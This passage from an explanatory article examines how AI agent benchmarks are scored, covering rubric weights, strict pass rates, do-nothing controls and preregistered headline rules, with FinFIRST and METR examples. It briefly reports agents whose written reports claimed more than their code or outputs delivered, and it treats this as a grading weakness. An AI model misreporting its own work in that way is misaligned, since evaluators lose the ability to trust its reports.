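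METR then reviewed one submission for each of 15 issues by hand. None was ready to merge, meaning a maintainer could not have added it to the project without further work. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests.

| Fault | Submissions that passed the tests | Submissions that failed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or incorrect | 1 of 4 | 11 of 11 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 4 of 4 | 10 of 11 |
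| Missing or inadequate documentation | 3 of 4 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Other problems with code quality | 2 of 4 | 7 of 11 |

If these five faults became a rubric with equal weights, the 15 submissions would average about 22%, lower than their 27% pass rate on the developers' tests. Partial credit can therefore be lower than the score from an outcome check. This can happen because the tests mainly checked what the code did, while the reviewers also looked at whether other people could maintain it.

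METR estimated that the submissions that passed the tests would need less additional human work, an average of 26 minutes compared with 42 minutes for all 15. In one example, the agent's function behaved exactly like the human version but was longer than necessary and lacked tests and documentation. Fixing it would have taken about 15 minutes.

The finding that no submission was ready to merge needs some caution. METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers, judged the submissions, and both projects have unusually strict standards. The sample also had only four passing submissions. If half of all passing submissions were good enough to merge, a sample that size would still contain none about 6% of the time. The result shows a weakness of the tests, but we can infer little from it about current agents because the model dates from early 2025.

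Newer benchmarks combine the two methods to try to close this gap. Cognition's FrontierCode tests agents on changes to real open-source projects, using hidden tests and a rubric to measure whether a maintainer could merge the result. A submission that fails any criterion marked as blocking scores zero. Artificial Analysis added FrontierCode 2.0 to its index in the same update that removed SciCode.

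In research tasks, the weakest outcome check is whether the program runs. Zhang and colleagues cite results from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. A Claude model's programs ran without errors in 92.2% of tasks but produced a satisfactory result in only 32.4%. Counting every error-free run as a success would have overstated the success rate by about 60 percentage points.

Numerical tests can also be too weak. Hu and colleagues tightened eight of them in SciCode. One had used input so symmetrical that it could not exercise all the algorithm's required steps, which meant a flawed program could pass. Far more defects, 192, rejected correct work, but lenient tests are harder to discover because a researcher whose program passes has little reason to report a problem.

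A rubric for open-ended research may not assess whether the finding is sound. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. A rubric about building and running the software could have given both projects high marks. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents complete the engineering but produce unacceptable research.

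### Reviewing both passes and failures

The simplest way to test a strict check is to run it on the benchmark's own reference solution. Hu and colleagues cite user reports that some of SciCode's reference solutions failed their own tests. A pass shows that the task is possible, but not that the check accepts other correct solutions, such as one with the opposite sign convention. To test that, the evaluator needs a second solution from an expert who has not seen the first.

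An evaluator can also have experts review a random sample of the agent's work, including both passes and failures. Let $s$ be the pass rate under the strict check, $a$ the share of passes that the experts reject, and $b$ the share of failures that they accept. The corrected success rate is

$$s(1-a) + (1-s)\,b$$

Suppose an agent passes 40% of its tasks, and the experts reject a quarter of those passes and accept a tenth of the failures. The corrected rate is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 36%. The rate falls by only four points because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out, although the check was wrong on 16% of the tasks. Reviewing only the failures would have raised the score to 46%, and reviewing only the passes would have lowered it to 30%.

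The sample must be large enough to detect mistakes. If reviewers find none among 30 passes, the true rate of wrongly accepted work could still be almost 10%. Reviewers should also judge the work without knowing whether it passed, since they may look harder for flaws in a submission they know failed.

Regrading identical work gives the clearest evidence of a scoring effect, as when it showed that GPT-5.5 had solved 12 more problems than first counted. If a gap remains after the tests are corrected, the best evidence that it is real is a specific error that experts can trace to the result, such as the wrong energy equation in SciCode. Missing documentation can justify rejecting a contribution to a shared software project, but it does not make an experiment's result wrong.

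## Checking a published score step by step

Most readers can't regrade an agent's work or have experts review it. They usually have only a paper or system card with one percentage per agent, and perhaps some tables in an appendix. That is often enough to work out what the percentage measures, or at least which conclusions it can't support.

An invented example runs through all the steps below. Two agents attempt three tasks, once each. The imaginary paper weights all criteria within a task equally, averages over the tasks, and reports 58.9% for agent A and 45.6% for agent B. These are the marks behind the scores, in the order code, execution, results:

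| Invented task | Criteria | Met by agent A | Met by agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 2 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Task 2 | 4 / 1 / 1 | 4 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Task 3 | 8 / 1 / 1 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 0 |

Agent A writes most of the code and gets none of it to run. Agent B completes Task 1 and does little else.

### Which criteria the judge marked

The paper should state which requirement types the judge marked and whether anyone reran the code. Without these details, a reader can't conclude that an agent replicated anything. The number of criteria can help show what was graded, since a PaperBench score based on 3,674 leaves covers only code. If the imaginary paper had graded only code, A would score 91.7% and B 50.0%, and A's lead would grow from 13 points to 42.

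The score also depends on what the judge read. Zhang and colleagues note that in 16% of the criterion assessments in AstaBench's end-to-end tests, the agent's report appeared to satisfy the criterion but conflicted with its code or output files. A judge that read only the reports could have scored the same work about 16 points higher.

### How much each criterion counts

The next step is to look for a scoring formula and a list of weights. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research everyday questions on the web, publishes a formula that normalises the weights within each task and then takes a per-task average. *MBABench-2.0* also publishes its category weights. Finance experts set these weights by judgement, so the weights may be wrong, but readers can try others.

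If a paper omits the weights, readers can't tell whether a ten-point gain came from a successful experiment or from more code. In the invented example, code accounts for 50% of the weight in Task 1, 67% in Task 2 and 80% in Task 3, an average of 66%.

When the central finding carries little weight, readers shouldn't assume that a high-scoring agent reached it. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* measures this problem with "failure score retention", the largest share of the score that an agent can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. If the result is the essential criterion in Task 3, an agent can miss it and keep 90% of the score.

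The same study found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. However, GPT-5.5 simulated the expert panel that decided which criteria were essential. The finding is a good reason to try other weights, but it does not prove the original ones were wrong.

### Scores by type, and other weights

Scoring each requirement type separately makes the difference between the two agents obvious. Averaged over the tasks, A scores 91.7% on code and 0% on both execution and results, while B scores 50.0% on code and 33.3% on both execution and results.

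If a paper doesn't report these scores, the reader can compare the headline score with code's share of the weight. A headline score below that share could come entirely from points for code. A's 58.9% is below code's 66%, so it doesn't show that A ran anything.

With the type scores, a reader can recompute the result under two or three defensible weightings, preferably chosen before seeing which agent each one favours. In this example, B leads by 38.9% to 30.6% if the three types have equal weight. A reader who cares mainly about reproduced findings might instead give code 20%, execution 30% and results 50%, and B then leads by 36.7% to 18.3%.

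A ranking is fairly safe if it holds under every reasonable weighting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over o1 in BasicAgent held under most weights. If the leader changes with the weights, the conclusion has to be narrower. The invented marks, for example, support the claim that A is better at writing code, but not that it is better at replicating papers.

### How many tasks the agent completed

A paper may call the all-criteria pass rate "strict", "perfect" or "full completion". The unit that the rate counts also needs checking. Zhang and colleagues describe a test of related-work sections in which o3-mini had a 20% pass rate for faithful citations. This means every citation passed in 20% of the sections, not that 20% of the citations were faithful.

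If the paper gives a score for every task, the reader can count the tasks at 100%. If it gives only an average, the pass rate can't be higher than that average, because every completed task contributes full marks. With three equally weighted tasks, A's 58.9% and B's 45.6% each allow at most one completed task. The reader can't tell from the headline scores which agent completed one, or whether either did.

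The formula $p^n$, which assumes independent criteria, is a poor substitute for a published pass rate. On FinFIRST, Wang and colleagues' set of financial research questions, it predicts a pass rate of about 47% for Claude Opus 5, but the model's rate was 69.11%.

A low pass rate changes how a score is interpreted most when the average looks respectable. Zhang and colleagues cite ResearchGym, a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published methods. Its main agent completed 26.5% of subtasks on average but beat the strongest baseline it was given in only one of 15 runs.

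### Which tasks and attempts went into the average

A reader needs to know how many tasks the score covers, whether they count equally, how many attempts the agent had and how missing runs were handled. The benchmark's size is not enough, because a score may cover only some of its tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that MLR-Bench has 201 research tasks but mainly uses ten of them for end-to-end runs. When a paper leaves these details out, its score can't safely be compared with one from another paper.

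The table shows which invented agent leads under each combination of weights, task rule and average. In the last column, each task counts in proportion to its number of criteria.

| Weights | Task rule | Tasks count equally | Tasks count by number of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria equal | Average | A, 58.9% to 45.6% | A, 60.0% to 35.0% |
| All criteria equal | Pass mark of 60% | A, 66.7% to 33.3% | A, 80.0% to 20.0% |
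| Three types equal | Average | B, 38.9% to 30.6% | A, 29.2% to 26.7% |
| Three types equal | Pass mark of 60% | B, 33.3% to 0% | B, 20.0% to 0% |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | Average | B, 36.7% to 18.3% | B, 24.0% to 17.5% |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | Pass mark of 60% | B, 33.3% to 0% | B, 20.0% to 0% |
| Any | All criteria required | B, 33.3% to 0% | B, 20.0% to 0% |

With equal weights for the three types, the leader depends on how the tasks are averaged, because the task that B completed has the fewest criteria. The pass mark can also change the leader. When all criteria count equally, A passes two tasks with a pass mark of 60% but none with 70%, which puts B ahead.

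The table is useful for showing which choices change the leader. B's lead in more rows is not evidence that B is better, since someone else could add more code-heavy weightings.

The number of attempts could also change the result. Suppose the table used B's best attempt at Task 1, and B had scored 0 on two other attempts at it. B's average for that task would be 33.3%, and with equal weights for the three types, its overall score would fall from 38.9% to 16.7%, well below A's.

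Three tasks are also far too few to tell which agent is better. A leads by 13 points in the headline score, but the standard error of that lead across tasks is 32 points. When the types are weighted equally, B leads by 8 points, with a standard error of 29.

### What an agent scores for doing no real work

The last item to look for is a control, an agent that does none of the work the benchmark is meant to measure. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them by leaving the database unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent running GPT-4o passed 35%.

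A control for research tasks often has to do more than return nothing. AstaBench's Faker control invents a whole study and earns partial credit for it. DiscoveryBench, which asks models to find relationships in data, has a control that is not given the data. Zhang and colleagues report that Llama-3 scored 11.5 without the data and 12.1 when it could write code to analyse the data, so most of its score could have come from the wording of the questions. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) uses a more demanding control that only tunes a published method's settings, which an agent should beat if it claims to have found a better method.

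A low score is hard to interpret without a control. Suppose a repository containing only a README file earns one code mark on Task 2 and two on Task 3 because the judge is too generous. It would score 12.2% under the imaginary paper's rule. B earned the same number of marks on those two tasks, so there would be no evidence that it did anything useful outside Task 1. The same judge must score the control and the agents under the same rule, or the comparison means little.

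### FinFIRST's three scores

Wang and colleagues make several of these checks easy by publishing three scores from the same set of marks. The unweighted score is the share of all 701 criteria that a model met. The weighted score uses points that experts assigned, and each of the 123 questions is worth 100 points. The strict score is the all-criteria pass rate.

One question asks for Meta's advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising. Its rubric has seven criteria. If a model finds the right sources and figures but gets the final division wrong, it misses two criteria worth 10 points each. It then scores 71% unweighted, 80% weighted and 0 under the strict rule.

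| Model | Unweighted | Weighted | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.59% | 87.61% | 69.11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.45% | 85.92% | 71.54% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.45% | 80.83% | 59.35% |
| GLM-5.3 | 79.32% | 80.61% | 60.98% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.89% | 76.75% | 44.72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.90% | 71.37% | 48.78% |

Across all 15 models tested, the strict score is 14 to 32 points below the weighted one, while the weighted and unweighted scores differ by at most 4.7 points. Weighting can still affect a comparison between models. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.3 by 5.1 points on the unweighted score and 0.2 on the weighted one, but trails it by 1.6 points, or two questions, on the strict score.

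The first two scores differ in aggregation as well as weighting, because the weighted score is a per-task average and the unweighted score is pooled across tasks. An unweighted per-task average would separate the effect of weighting from that of pooling.

Wang and colleagues also publish scores for three groups of criteria: finding information, verifying sources, and calculating and presenting the answer. Claude Opus 5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol on all three, so no reweighting of the groups would reverse their order. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.3 under the published weights, which give source verification only 17% of the points, but GLM-5.3 would lead by 1.3 points if the groups were weighted equally.

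Incomplete evidence also helps explain why Gemini 3.7 Flash beats DeepSeek V4 Flash on the weighted score but loses on the strict one. On the 118 questions where Wang and colleagues could separate the answer from its evidence, Gemini answered 78 correctly and DeepSeek 70. But 27 of Gemini's correct answers lacked complete evidence, compared with 12 of DeepSeek's.

FinFIRST still lacks two items from the procedure: a control, such as a model that answers from memory without searching, and an estimate of uncertainty for its scores, which come from one run per model. The judge, GLM-5.1, belongs to the same family as three of the models it graded. Its marks agreed well with human experts' marks on 50 sampled answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this overall figure does not rule out a small bias toward its own family.

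### What benchmark authors should publish

For end-to-end research, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the weights, the denominators, missing or failed runs, and the resources each agent had. They also recommend separating whole-task completion from average component performance. This is good advice, but a paper can follow it and still leave readers unable to try a different scoring rule.

Publishing leaf-level marks would solve that problem. Authors could release one file with a row for each leaf criterion in each run, giving the task, requirement type, path weight and mark. Readers could use it to calculate the scores by type, the all-criteria pass rate and the uncertainty over tasks, though the do-nothing baseline would need a separate run. The file would be small, with about 25,000 rows for three runs of PaperBench. Authors should still print the main figures in the paper, since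 most readers won't do the calculations.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing evaluation results question by question, because averages can hide faulty questions and the detailed data already exist when an evaluation ends. To show that sharing these data is practical, the paper's team collected more than 10.7 million responses in one format. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers another shared format. A serious risk is that future models could train on published test material. Rubric authors can reduce this risk by releasing each criterion's marks, type and weight while keeping its wording private.

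The headline score should be reported with its uncertainty over tasks. According to *New Report*, an announcement from NIST, the US standards agency, common ways of analysing benchmark results may not quantify uncertainty accurately.

Current practice falls well short of this. Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular agent benchmarks against a list that included statistical significance and baselines, and none met every reporting item. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published AI results and found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Their software collected much of this information automatically, so some of the missing details may exist in places it did not search. They also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party, which leaves readers with little to check those scores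 against.

### Fixing the headline rule in advance

One objection to publishing several scores is that everyone can quote the most flattering one. On FinFIRST, Anthropic can already claim first place on the weighted score and OpenAI on the strict one.

The best way to prevent evaluators from selecting a favorable score is to choose the headline rule before running the evaluation. The rule should specify the weights, task rule, averaging method, number of attempts, judge version and treatment of missing answers. Evaluators can then report other scores without leaving doubt about which is the headline. Publishing only one score does not prevent selection, because evaluators may have tried several rules and reported the result they liked.

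*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a similar commitment for experiments on how agents behave. Researchers would register their main outcome, decision rule, and exact judge and prompt before collecting data. Vaccaro illustrates the need for this with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 versions of the experiment. Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarks less vulnerable because their metrics are fixed, but fixed metrics offer little protection when evaluators can still choose the weights or the pass mark.

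The choice should depend on the purpose of the test. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends defining in advance what an evaluation measures and using the same rubrics and graders for every model. Agent evaluations are outside its scope, but it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

Committing to a scoring rule in advance does not stop a company from choosing one that favors its agent. If the company knows its agent writes good code but rarely finishes a task, it can commit to a rule that weights code heavily. The benchmark's developers should therefore set the rule, not the companies entering agents. If the developers later need to change it, for example after finding faulty criteria, they should regrade the old submissions and publish the scores under both rules, so that readers can tell whether a higher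 score reflects a better agent or a more generous rubric.
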